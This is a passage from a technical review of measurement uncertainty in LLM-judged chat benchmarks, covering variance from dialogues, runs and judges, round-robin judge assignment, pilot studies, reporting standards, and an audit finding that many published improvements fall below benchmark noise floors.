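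Rank intervals also depend on what the researcher treats as a unit. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate units, the models were clearly distinct. When they treated subjects as the units, the intervals overlapped, and three models could hold fourth place. The corresponding mistake in chat benchmarks is to resample turns instead of dialogues.

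### Groups instead of a strict order

In the five-model example, a leaderboard could justifiably report that A, B and C are candidates for first place and that E is last. The same intervals also support claims about the top k. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) certifies a model as in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better. By that rule, A and B can be certified as in the top three at the chosen confidence level, but C can't be.

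Separate tiers don't always work, because two models can differ from each other even when neither is distinguishable from a third. Here, the tests distinguish B from D but don't distinguish C from either one. Putting C in either tier would suggest a difference that the tests didn't find. Letters can show the overlapping groups instead, with A and B labeled a, C labeled ab, D labeled b and E labeled c. Sharing a letter means that the tests didn't find a difference between the models, not that the models are equal.

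With thousands of questions, tests can detect differences too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore test whether the gap between models exceeds a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points on MMLU, their rank intervals overlapped even when every result counted as a unit.

When almost none of the differences in a ranking are statistically resolved, researchers can present the ranking as a description of the data and draw conclusions only from paired comparisons. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) took this approach in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, where they compared methods of predicting whether a model would complete multi-turn tasks. They used four sets of 50 to 200 tasks each.

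## Dividing a budget among dialogues, runs and judges, and reporting the result

A fixed budget can fund more dialogues, more runs or more judges. How much each one helps depends on its contribution to the variance of the score. Zhu and colleagues estimated all these contributions from one MT-Bench experiment, in which five models each completed the benchmark ten times and the same five models judged every reply.

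### The variance formula

Suppose a model completes k runs of n dialogues, and q judges, picked at random from a panel of Q, score every reply. The variance of the model's score is then

variance = σ²_dialogue / n + σ²_run / (nk) + σ²_residual / (nkq) + (σ²_judge / q) × (Q − q) / (Q − 1)

The first two terms are dialogue sampling noise and generation noise. The residual covers anything specific to one judge's scoring of one reply, including rerun noise and a judge's preference for certain dialogues. The last term comes from the judges' offsets, which measure how far each judge's average for this model lies from the panel's average. It contains neither n nor k, so adding dialogues or runs doesn't change it. It disappears when the whole panel scores, because the offsets sum to zero.

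GPT-5.2's overall average is 8.72. The five judges' averages differ from it by −0.81, +0.09, −0.05, +0.99 and −0.23. The average squared difference is 0.34, which is σ²_judge.

| Variance on MT-Bench | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Runs | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
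| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |
| Judge offsets | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |

With 80 dialogues, one run and one randomly chosen judge, GPT-5.2's score has a variance of

0.634/80 + 0.076/80 + 0.564/80 + 0.339 = 0.355

The standard error is √0.355, or 0.60 points, and the judge term makes up 95.5% of the variance. For the other models, the judge term's share is between 94.7% and 97.0%. If all five judges score every reply, the judge term drops out and the residual shrinks to 0.564/400, which gives a variance of 0.0103 and a standard error of 0.10 points.

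The 95% share applies to a single model's score, measured against the panel's average. It overstates the problem for comparisons between models, because a judge who is strict with every model lowers both scores. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash has a standard deviation of 0.25 points across the five judges, much less than the 0.58 and 0.66 for their separate scores. That is still more than the noise from everything else, which is about 0.17 for this gap if the two models' dialogue scores are uncorrelated, and usually less with pairing.

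### Why the published intervals are narrower

For GPT-5.2, Zhu and colleagues report 95% intervals of ±0.16, ±0.11 and ±0.12 under three of the judges, or about ±0.13 on average. These intervals leave out the judge term, which is correct for a score under one named judge. But the other three terms give a standard error of √(1.274/80), or 0.126, and a 95% interval of ±0.25.

The printed figures therefore extend about one standard error on each side instead of 1.96. Averaging over all ten runs can't explain the gap, because that would still give at least ±0.18. The paper doesn't explain it, and the MindEval intervals don't show the same pattern. For MT-Bench, ±0.25 is the safer figure.

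### What each purchase buys

The table applies the formula to GPT-5.2. One scoring means that one judge rates both turns of one dialogue.

| Dialogues | Runs | Judges | Scorings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 0.596 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 160 | 0.589 |
| 80 | 2 | 1 | 160 | 0.592 |
| 80 | 1 | 2 | 160 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.585 |
| 80 | 5 | 1 | 400 | 0.590 |
| 80 | 1 | 5 | 400 | 0.101 |

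Spending five times as much on dialogues or runs barely changes the result when one judge does all the scoring, and it can make the reported interval more misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated tests on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, taking the average over three judges and five prompt wordings as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around that one judge's result.

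Once several judges share the scoring, what to add next depends on the benchmark. With all five judges, a second run of every dialogue cuts GPT-5.2's standard error on MT-Bench by about 6%. On MindEval, where a simulated patient makes each conversation different, the model's run variance (0.047) is more than twice its dialogue variance (0.021), and a second run cuts the standard error by up to 23%. Where new dialogues are available, adding them still reduces the variance at least as much as adding the same number of repeat conversations.

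Returns from a larger design diminish quickly. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would take off only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, which has an answer key and no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that added questions first and prompt wordings afterwards.

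### Three ways to assign judges

Having every judge score every reply is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues compared it with two cheaper schemes. Suppose the budget allows b scorings per dialogue.

- **All judges:** the model generates b/Q replies to each dialogue, and the whole panel scores each one.
- **Random judge:** the model generates b replies, and a randomly chosen judge scores each one.
- **Round-robin:** the model generates b replies, and the judges take turns. Zhu and colleagues call this CyclicJudge.

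Leaving out σ²_dialogue / n, which is the same for all three, the variances with 80 dialogues and five scorings of each are:

| Assignment | Variance | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | (Qσ²_run + σ²_residual) / (nb) | 0.0024 | 0.0070 |
| Random judge | (σ²_run + σ²_judge + σ²_residual) / (nb) | 0.0024 | 0.0067 |
| Round-robin | (σ²_run + σ²_residual) / (nb) | 0.0016 | 0.0044 |

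The round-robin cancels the offsets because each judge does an equal share of the scoring. This works even with one run and one scoring per dialogue. Each of the five judges then scores 16 of the 80 dialogues, so each offset has a weight of one fifth in the average, and the five offsets add up to zero. For GPT-5.2, the standard error is 0.126, compared with 0.596 for the same number of scorings by one randomly chosen judge.

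Most of that gain comes from dividing the scoring among several judges, since picking a judge at random for each dialogue already lowers the standard error to 0.142. With five scorings per dialogue, the round-robin's variance is 35% lower only if the set of dialogues is treated as fixed. Once dialogue sampling noise is included, the standard error is 0.102 with random judges, 0.098 with the round-robin, and 0.101 when all five judges score a single reply. Zhu and colleagues count only the cost of judging. When conversations are long and expensive to generate, having all five judges score the same conversation is nearly as precise and needs a fifth as many conversations.

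A few details matter in practice:

- Every model needs the same assignment of judges to dialogues. Otherwise differences in strictness leak into the comparison.
- The dialogues need shuffling first. If judge 1 took the first 16 dialogues of MT-Bench in category order, it would be the only judge of writing. Giving each judge two dialogues from every category avoids this.
- When the dialogues don't divide evenly, the leftover bias is tiny. With 82 dialogues, two judges score one extra each, which shifts GPT-5.2's score by at most 0.013 points.
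- The ordinary formula s / √n treats the differences between judges as noise, so it gives 0.142 instead of 0.126. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores before calculating the spread corrects this.

The round-robin also makes it hard to see which judge favours which model. With the paired standard deviation of 1.34 from the earlier example, the gap between two models under a single judge has a standard error of 0.34 on 16 dialogues. Detecting such a preference requires every judge to score the same set of replies.

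Anand looked for the best split when every judge scores every reply. For 120 scorings per system on MT-Bench, the best design was 30 dialogues with four judges, and for 1,080 it was 108 dialogues with ten. At every budget, it was best for each judge to score each reply only once. With Anand's nine-judge estimates, the 30-by-4 design gives each system's score a standard error of 0.14 on the 0–5 scale, compared with 0.19 for one judge and 120 dialogues. Rotating the same four judges over 120 dialogues would give 0.11, but it requires writing 90 more dialogues and running every system on them.

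Anand treats the judges as a sample from a wider pool, so their disagreement contributes to the error no matter how many of them score. Zhu and colleagues aim to estimate the panel's own average, so their formula has no judge term when the full panel scores.

All these calculations assume that every scoring costs the same. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) covers judges with different prices, where each price is known but each judge's variance on each item is not. Its adaptive method beat an equal split of the budget. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) covers a single judge and directs repeat scorings to the items with the noisiest scores. A cheap, consistent judge may still have a large offset.

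### The ranking test

Zhu and colleagues also tested how often each scheme recovers the panel's ranking. At each budget, they drew 5,000 random subsamples of their data and checked whether the top model matched the one in the full data. With five scorings per dialogue on MT-Bench, the top model differed in 51% of subsamples when one randomly chosen judge did all the scoring, and in 20% with the round-robin. At 50 scorings per dialogue, the round-robin's rate fell to 0.2%, while the single judge's stayed at about 50%.

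The individual judges' averages explain that 50%. Two of the five judges ranked a different model first than the panel did, which accounts for 40%, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored Gemini and itself almost equally, which adds about 10%. On MindEval, one judge in five disagreed with the panel about the winner, and a single judge picked the wrong winner about 20% of the time, while all the schemes with several judges picked the right one every time.

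The test covers only five models, which also serve as the five judges. It treats the panel's average as the truth, so a bias that all five judges share counts as correct. Every sample also uses the same 80 dialogues, so the 0.2% figure shows only how reliably the round-robin reproduces the panel's ranking on those dialogues. The top two models could easily change places on 80 new dialogues, because Gemini leads GPT-5.2 by only 0.03 points and the choice of dialogues alone gives that difference a standard error of up to 0.11.

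### Running a pilot first

A pilot is a small test that estimates the variances before the main run. It needs at least two runs and two judges, and every judge must score every reply. For example, 30 dialogues, two runs and five judges take 300 scorings per model. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. From each score, subtract the reply's average over the judges and the judge's offset. The variance of what remains is σ²_residual.
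2. Average the judges' scores for each reply, then split the variance of these averages into B (between dialogues) and W (between runs), as with repeated runs under one judge.
3. B is σ²_dialogue, and σ²_run = W − σ²_residual / q.
4. Average the squared judge offsets, with a small correction for noise, to get σ²_judge.

For a planned comparison of two models, the same steps can be applied to the differences between their scores. This measures the judge disagreement that affects which model ranks higher. The minimum detectable difference then shows whether the design is large enough.

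Small pilots estimate these variances imprecisely. If the effects are normally distributed, the true dialogue variance could be roughly 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate from 30 dialogues. If that estimate implies that a benchmark needs 100 dialogues, the true requirement could be anywhere from 60 to 180. The judge variance is much less certain. With five judges, treated as a sample from a wider pool, it could be between 0.4 and 8 times the estimate.

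Subtraction can also produce a negative variance estimate. Zhu and colleagues got negative estimates for the run variances of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and set them to zero. The zeros mean that the variance was too small to detect among the other noise, and they don't prove that either model replies equally well on every run.

Estimates of how much models truly differ need a similar correction. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* shows that the spread of estimated abilities is too large because it includes estimation error. By Anand's MT-Bench estimates, the true variance between systems is 0.044, but the variance of their observed averages on 30 dialogues under one judge would be about 0.095. Anand found that even with 42 systems, the uncertainty in the variance between systems exceeded 100% of the estimate, while the minimum detectable difference was accurate to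 about 7%. The minimum detectable difference is a better basis for planning because it doesn't depend on how much the systems differ.

Deciding whether to add dialogues, runs or judges is easier than working out exactly how many to add. In Messing's simulations, pilots identified the most useful design change every time under the default assumptions. A rough estimate is enough to find a source of uncertainty as dominant as the judge offsets on MT-Bench.

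### Choosing dialogues that separate models

A dialogue on which every model scores 9 contributes almost nothing to a comparison. Anand therefore screened 71 candidate requests by having five systems answer them and GPT-4.1 score the answers twice. Anand named the 38 requests on which the systems' scores varied most Sieve, and used 30 of them in the main study. GPT-4.1 was not a judge in the main study.

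The variance between systems was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench (0.456 against 0.044). But the systems also differed more in which requests they did well on, and the judges disagreed more about particular replies. The smallest difference that one judge could detect fell from 2.67 to 1.77 standard deviations of the systems' scores. It was lower still on Arena-Hard, at 1.57, without this screening.

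The set may overfit the models used to choose it. Some evidence suggests that Sieve's advantage carries over. It appeared with judges from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the requests that best separated one random half of the systems were largely the same as those that best separated the other. However, when Anand kept only ten frontier models, systems accounted for 1.9% of the score variance on Sieve, less than the 2.8% on MT-Bench. Requests that separate weak models from strong ones may not separate strong models from one another.

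Tests on other benchmarks give mixed results. *DatBench* (2026), which evaluates models that read images, found that random subsets can preserve the broad ranking but miss the questions needed to separate similar models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) used a statistical model to select the most informative questions, but this recovered the full benchmark's ranking no more reliably than random selection. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), subsets chosen with Qwen3 models also separated Qwen2.5 models better than the full benchmarks did. But on the mathematics set GSM8K, selection with Qwen3 alone gave a Kendall's tau of 0.73 with the full ranking, versus 1.00 for selection across model families.

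The best test of a selection method is how well it works on new models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose whole benchmarks using older models and then predicted the scores of models released later. One selection method stayed at or near the top, while another fell behind. Designers of a chat benchmark can run the same check by choosing dialogues with one group of models and measuring the improvement on another. They should also publish results on a random set of dialogues, because a score on selected dialogues does not estimate performance on the population they came from.

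### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the uncertainty and to see which sources it includes.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Dialogues | Number, turns in each, source and any selection |
| Runs | Number per dialogue, temperature, and the simulated user's model and settings |
| Judges | Exact versions, prompt, scale, temperature, reasoning budget and assignment to dialogues |
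| Judge repeats | Number of reruns, whether caching was off, and failed scorings |
| Interval | Method, confidence level and the unit resampled |
| Comparison | Paired difference, its interval, the correlation and the minimum detectable difference |
| Data | Every score, labelled by dialogue, run and judge |

The resampled unit matters because some published intervals measure only the variation between reruns. Messing notes that the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which ranks models on computer tasks, bases its intervals on repeated trials of the same 89 tasks. The width of those intervals is a lower bound on the uncertainty about performance on other tasks.

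Recommendations differ on judge repeats. Ayyagari asks for at least five reruns for every leaderboard entry, plus a second judge from another model family. Anand's calculations favour scoring each reply once and spending the rest of the budget on more judges. A researcher can meet both aims by rerunning each judge five times on the pilot's saved replies, to measure its noise, and scoring the main run once. Ayyagari's own analysis supports this, since the choice of prompts caused most of the uncertainty between neighbouring models and judge reruns added little.

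Reports should also include how many versions of a model or judging prompt the developer tried. Messing estimates that a developer who submitted 27 equally good versions to Chatbot Arena and published only the best would gain 56 points on the Arena's rating scale with one judge and one prompt, and 32 points with three judges and five prompts.

For the main table, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, with a second table for paired differences. Releasing the individual scores lets readers compare pairs that the authors didn't test. With invented numbers, a sentence of results could read:

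"Models A and B each completed one run of 80 two-turn dialogues at the default temperature, with five judges in rotation. Model A scored 7.90 and model B 7.50, a paired difference of 0.40 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.69, from a bootstrap over dialogues with the judge panel fixed)."

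## How often published differences fall within the noise

### MT-Bench and Arena-Hard in 2024

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced Arena-Hard and compared it with MT-Bench on 20 chat models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Llama 2 70B. They calculated a 95% bootstrap interval for each model's score, and counted each of the 190 possible pairs of models as separated if the two intervals didn't overlap.

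| Benchmark | Separated pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 43 | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for reply length | 158 | 83.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 166 | 87.4% |

This criterion misses many real differences, as does any check for overlapping intervals. When two models have equal standard errors, it requires a gap of 3.92 standard errors, while an unpaired test requires 2.77 and a paired test requires 1.75 at a correlation of 0.6. If the gaps among the 20 models followed a normal distribution, the share of MT-Bench pairs separated would rise from 22.6% to about 39% with the unpaired test and 59% with the paired one. Correcting for 190 comparisons would lower both figures.

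*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, illustrates the same problem with the published MMLU scores of nine models. The scores come without the models' answers to individual questions, so the library has to use an unpaired test. Its count of neighbouring models it cannot distinguish is therefore an upper limit.

The 2024 analysis may also have made MT-Bench look more precise than it was. Li and colleagues list the benchmark as having 160 prompts per model. If they resampled the 160 ratings separately instead of the 80 dialogues, the intervals were too narrow.

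Size explains only part of Arena-Hard's advantage. Under the same normal model, expanding MT-Bench from 80 to 500 dialogues would raise its share of separated pairs from 22.6% to about 63%, well short of Arena-Hard's 87.4%. Arena-Hard also has harder requests and uses pairwise scoring.

A benchmark can also separate models with statistical confidence but put them in the wrong order. Li and colleagues drew 250 requests at random from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These requests separated 75.6% of model pairs, but their ranking had a correlation of only 0.46 with the ranking from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of 0.90, though it left most pairs unresolved.

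### Neighbours on a leaderboard

Many of those 190 pairs are models far apart in score. Neighbouring models are harder to tell apart, and Ayyagari tested them with a paired bootstrap on two larger single-turn benchmarks. Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs. The last column below is an estimate from the published counts, not one of Ayyagari's results.

| Benchmark and judge | Unresolved pairs, of 9 | From prompt sampling alone | From judge reruns alone | Estimate for 80 prompts |
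|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (500 prompts), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Between two and seven of the nine pairs are unresolved, mostly because of the choice of prompts. Variation between judge reruns can leave several pairs unresolved on its own, but prompt sampling nearly always leaves those same pairs unresolved too. Adding judge noise to prompt sampling raised the count in only one of the seven rows, and only by one, so a perfectly repeatable judge would hardly help.

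Going from 500 prompts to 80 multiplies the standard error by √(500/80), or 2.5, so a gap must be 2.5 times as large to be resolved. Gaps between neighbours roughly follow an exponential distribution when scores are scattered at random. If they do here, a resolved share of R at 500 prompts falls to R^2.5 at 80. Under Gemini 2.5 Pro, a third of the Arena-Hard pairs were resolved, so the estimate for 80 prompts is (1/3)^2.5, or 6%, which is about half a pair out of nine.

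This count is for 80 single-turn prompts with pairwise verdicts. MT-Bench has two turns per dialogue and uses ratings, so its count could differ. Ayyagari doesn't give that count, but considers MT-Bench differences of less than 0.2 points unsupported.

All these counts depend on how close the models' scores are. Anand found that systems next to each other in the true top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on a 0–5 scale. With one judge, the benchmarks would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

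Adding models to a leaderboard also narrows the gaps between neighbours. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on single-turn German tasks for public administration. Of the 38 neighbouring pairs, only seven had non-overlapping intervals on summarisation, two on question answering and one on topic extraction. Non-overlap is the strict criterion from 2024, so a paired test would probably separate more pairs. On question answering, 16 models were tied at the top by this standard. The benchmark still distinguished strong models from weak ones, since scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 and the median interval was only 0.028 wide. *MÖVE* recommends reading the question-answering and topic-extraction rankings as tiers.

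### Fifteen expected orderings

Ayyagari also tested 15 predictions, each that one model would beat another on a particular benchmark, by having judges score the saved replies again. Seven predictions were based on companies' own product tiers, four on public leaderboards, two on model generations and two on Ayyagari's own expectations. A prediction passed only if it held for every available judge in all ten reruns.

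| Outcome | Predictions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge upheld it in every rerun | 8 | Claude Opus 4.5 beats Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench |
| Judges disagreed about the winner | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 beats Claude Opus 4.1 on Arena-Hard |
| One judge's winner changed between reruns | 2 | Llama-4-Maverick beats Llama-3.3-70B on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Every judge preferred the other model | 2 | Qwen3-235B beats Qwen3-Next-80B on AlpacaEval 2 |

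With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, 12 of the 15 would have passed. The comparison of the two Opus models shows why one judge can mislead. Opus 4.5 won all ten reruns with Gemini as judge, but only five with Claude Haiku 4.5 and four with each of the two Sonnet judges. Someone who reran only Gemini would have concluded that the result was stable.

Noise doesn't explain all seven failures. In two of them, every judge consistently preferred the other model, so the prediction was most likely wrong, at least for that benchmark. One of these two cases is less clear because Claude Opus 4.5's replies were 43% shorter than Qwen3-235B's, and some judges changed their preference after a correction for length.

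Both MT-Bench predictions passed, but each compared a company's flagship with one of its small models. The test also reused the same replies to the same prompts, so a passing result could still depend on which 80 dialogues the benchmark contains. Because Ayyagari chose the 15 predictions, the pass rate of 8 in 15 doesn't estimate how many published comparisons would hold up.

### An audit of published improvements

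To study published claims directly, Anand fixed five search queries before reading any papers, then used them to collect 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. A language model extracted information from a random sample of 320, quoting the text as evidence for each answer. It succeeded for 312 papers, of which 227 used a judge to compare systems.

These papers yielded 157 usable headline improvements. Sixty were on rating scales that Anand could convert to a 0–5 scale, and 53 were win rates. Anand left out the other 44 because their scales had no clear conversion.

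Anand compared the improvements with a noise floor, defined as

floor = 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ)

where σ²_δ is the error variance of one system's score, including the system-by-judge interaction. This is the threshold for significance at the 5% level, which is lower than the minimum detectable difference at 80% power.

For MT-Bench with one judge, the floor is 0.63 points with 30 dialogues and 0.54 with all 80. All 17 MT-Bench improvements in the sample are below the floor, with a median of 0.17. On MT-Bench's own scale of 1 to 10, the median improvement is 0.31 points and the 80-dialogue floor is 0.97. GPT-4's 1.05-point lead over GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 only just exceeded that floor.

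For win rates, the floor is 10.1 percentage points on a benchmark the size of Arena-Hard and 9.8 on one the size of AlpacaEval 2. The median claimed difference was 7.0 points, and 37 of the 53 claims (70%) were below the floor. With two judges, the floors drop to 7.5 and 7.1 points, and 27 claims are still below them.

These comparisons are less direct than the one for MT-Bench. Anand measured the win-rate floors with different requests and a different baseline from the published papers, and the experiment had only 11 systems and four judges. The same problem affects the other 43 improvements on rating scales, most of which come from benchmarks that Anand never measured. If the measured floors for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are applied to all 60 improvements, 60% to 73% fall below the floors, which Anand treats as an upper limit.

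### How much the papers disclose

| Detail | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of replies | 15.9% |

To check the model's coding, a person read 30 of the papers without seeing its answers. The person found statements about repetition in five papers, and the model found them in six. They disagreed on only one paper, so the coding of this item looks reliable. The 19.8% probably still overstates repeated testing, because some of the papers it counts scored each pair twice just to swap the order of the replies.

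About a third of the papers omit either the judge or the number of items, so nobody can calculate even an approximate floor for them. Anand reports that improvements exceeded MT-Bench's floor more often in papers that gave both details (14 of 35, or 40%) than in papers that didn't (6 of 25, or 24%). A test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the data don't show that better disclosure goes with stronger results.

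### The same claims with a fixed judge

Anand set the floor by treating the judge as one drawn from the pool of nine, which suits a claim about quality in general. The floor should be lower for a paper that claims only a higher score under one named judge, such as GPT-4.

Anand doesn't report a floor for a fixed judge, but the two published floors are enough to calculate one. The squared floor has one part that stays constant and another that shrinks with the number of dialogues:

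floor² = A + C / n

A comes from the judge's preferences for particular systems, and C from everything else. Subtracting the squared floor at 80 dialogues from the one at 30 removes A:

C = (0.63² − 0.54²) / (1/30 − 1/80) = 5.05

fixed-judge floor at 80 dialogues = √(5.05 / 80) = 0.25

Because the published floors are rounded, this result could be anywhere between 0.24 and 0.26. It can be checked against the variance estimates in Anand's appendix. The two for how systems and judges vary across dialogues give 0.23, and adding judge rerun noise raises the figure to about 0.25.

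| With 80 dialogues and one judge | 0–5 scale | MT-Bench's 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, judge drawn from the pool of nine | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Floor, judge drawn from six current models (estimate) | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Floor, fixed judge (calculated above) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Median published improvement | 0.17 | 0.31 |

(The estimate for six current models assumes that only the system-by-judge interaction changes.)

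The median improvement is below the lowest of these floors, so at least nine of the 17 claims also fail the easier test. The other eight improvements are between 0.17 and 0.54, and some may pass.

The fixed-judge floor may still be too high for many papers. It describes a typical pair from Anand's 42 systems, which range from 2024 models to the current frontier. A model before and after extra training may form a much more similar pair, with more closely correlated scores, so a smaller gap could be significant. In the earlier paired example, the significant gap was 0.29 on MT-Bench's scale, or 0.16 on the 0–5 scale, which is just below the median claim. Testing whether such a gap is significant requires the scores for each dialogue.

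The template matters less. On matched data, switching from Anand's generic rubric to MT-Bench's template lowered the 30-dialogue floor only from 0.61 to 0.56.

For win rates, holding the judge fixed reverses the main result on a benchmark with 500 requests. The published floors are 19.1 points with 30 requests and 10.1 with 500, but the same calculation with a fixed judge gives 4.1 points with 500. The median claim is 7.0 points, so at least half of the 53 claims would exceed that floor. With only 80 dialogues, the fixed-judge floor would be about 10 points, and at least half of the claims would fall below it.

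### Why a claim below the floor can still be true

A real improvement can easily be smaller than the floor, the smallest difference a benchmark can establish. Suppose a new model's true lead on MT-Bench is 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. With a fixed judge, the standard error of the difference is 0.25 / 1.96, or 0.128, so the lead is 1.33 standard errors. The new model would score higher in about 91% of tests on fresh sets of 80 dialogues, but the difference would be significant in only about 26%. If the judge were also drawn at random from the pool of nine, these figures would be 73% and 9%.

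Anand's check on false alarms also suggests that low power is the main problem. The usual procedure found a significant difference in only 2.5% of comparisons between two independent sets of replies from the same system, where the true difference is zero.

Several results that are not significant individually can also be significant together. If a model leads by 1.33 standard errors on each of four independent benchmarks of equal precision, its average lead is 2.66 times the standard error of that average, which is significant (p = 0.008). This works only if the researchers report every benchmark they tried. If they drop the ones where the new model lost, the remaining results will tend to agree even when there is no improvement.

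For the same reason, the audit can't show how many of the 17 improvements are real. All of them are headline results, and papers rarely choose a decline as their headline result. Even if none of the methods worked, a collection of headline results would consist mostly of small gains.

### Gaps that small benchmarks can resolve

Large differences are visible even on small sets. On their 103 mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that their training method raised the multi-turn solve rate of all five models they trained, with the 95% interval for each paired improvement starting at 13.5 points or higher. When the models received all the information in a single message, the intervals before and after training overlapped for every model, so any single-turn change remained uncertain.

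Changing the judge doesn't always disrupt a ranking either. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, had GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each score 22 models. A model's score differed by up to 8.7 percentage points between judges, but the rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that the judges agreed about which models were strong and which were weak. It is little evidence that they agreed about the order of adjacent models, because small changes in order barely affect a correlation over 22 models. If two judges disagreed about first and second place, third and fourth, and so on through all 11 such pairs, the correlation would still be 0.988.

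Using more dialogues makes smaller gaps between models easier to detect. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs several multi-turn benchmarks in a common format, tested nine models on the 1,388 dialogues of MT-Bench-101 (a separate benchmark from MT-Bench), with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The intervals, computed by resampling whole dialogues, are only 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points wide. Of the 36 pairs of models, 24 have intervals that don't overlap.

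Even at that size, seven of the eight pairs of models adjacent in the ranking have overlapping intervals, and the top four models (Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B) are within one percentage point of each other. With the same scores but only 80 dialogues, the intervals would be about 4.2 times as wide. Only 4 of the 36 possible pairs would then have non-overlapping intervals, all involving GLM-5, the lowest-scoring model.

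Differences between models are easier to distinguish from noise when scores are widely spread, as they are on Multi-IF, which tests whether models follow instructions over several turns. Multi-IF scores run from 26% to 75%, compared with 85% to 94% on MT-Bench-101, and 32 of the 36 pairs of models on Multi-IF have non-overlapping intervals. Five of the intervals look too narrow, because they seem to come from the full set of 4,501 dialogues, while the toolkit's main results use a sample of 1,003. DeepSeek-V3.2's reported score of 65.1% also lies just outside its own interval. Widening the five intervals to suit the smaller sample would still leave about 31 pairs separated.
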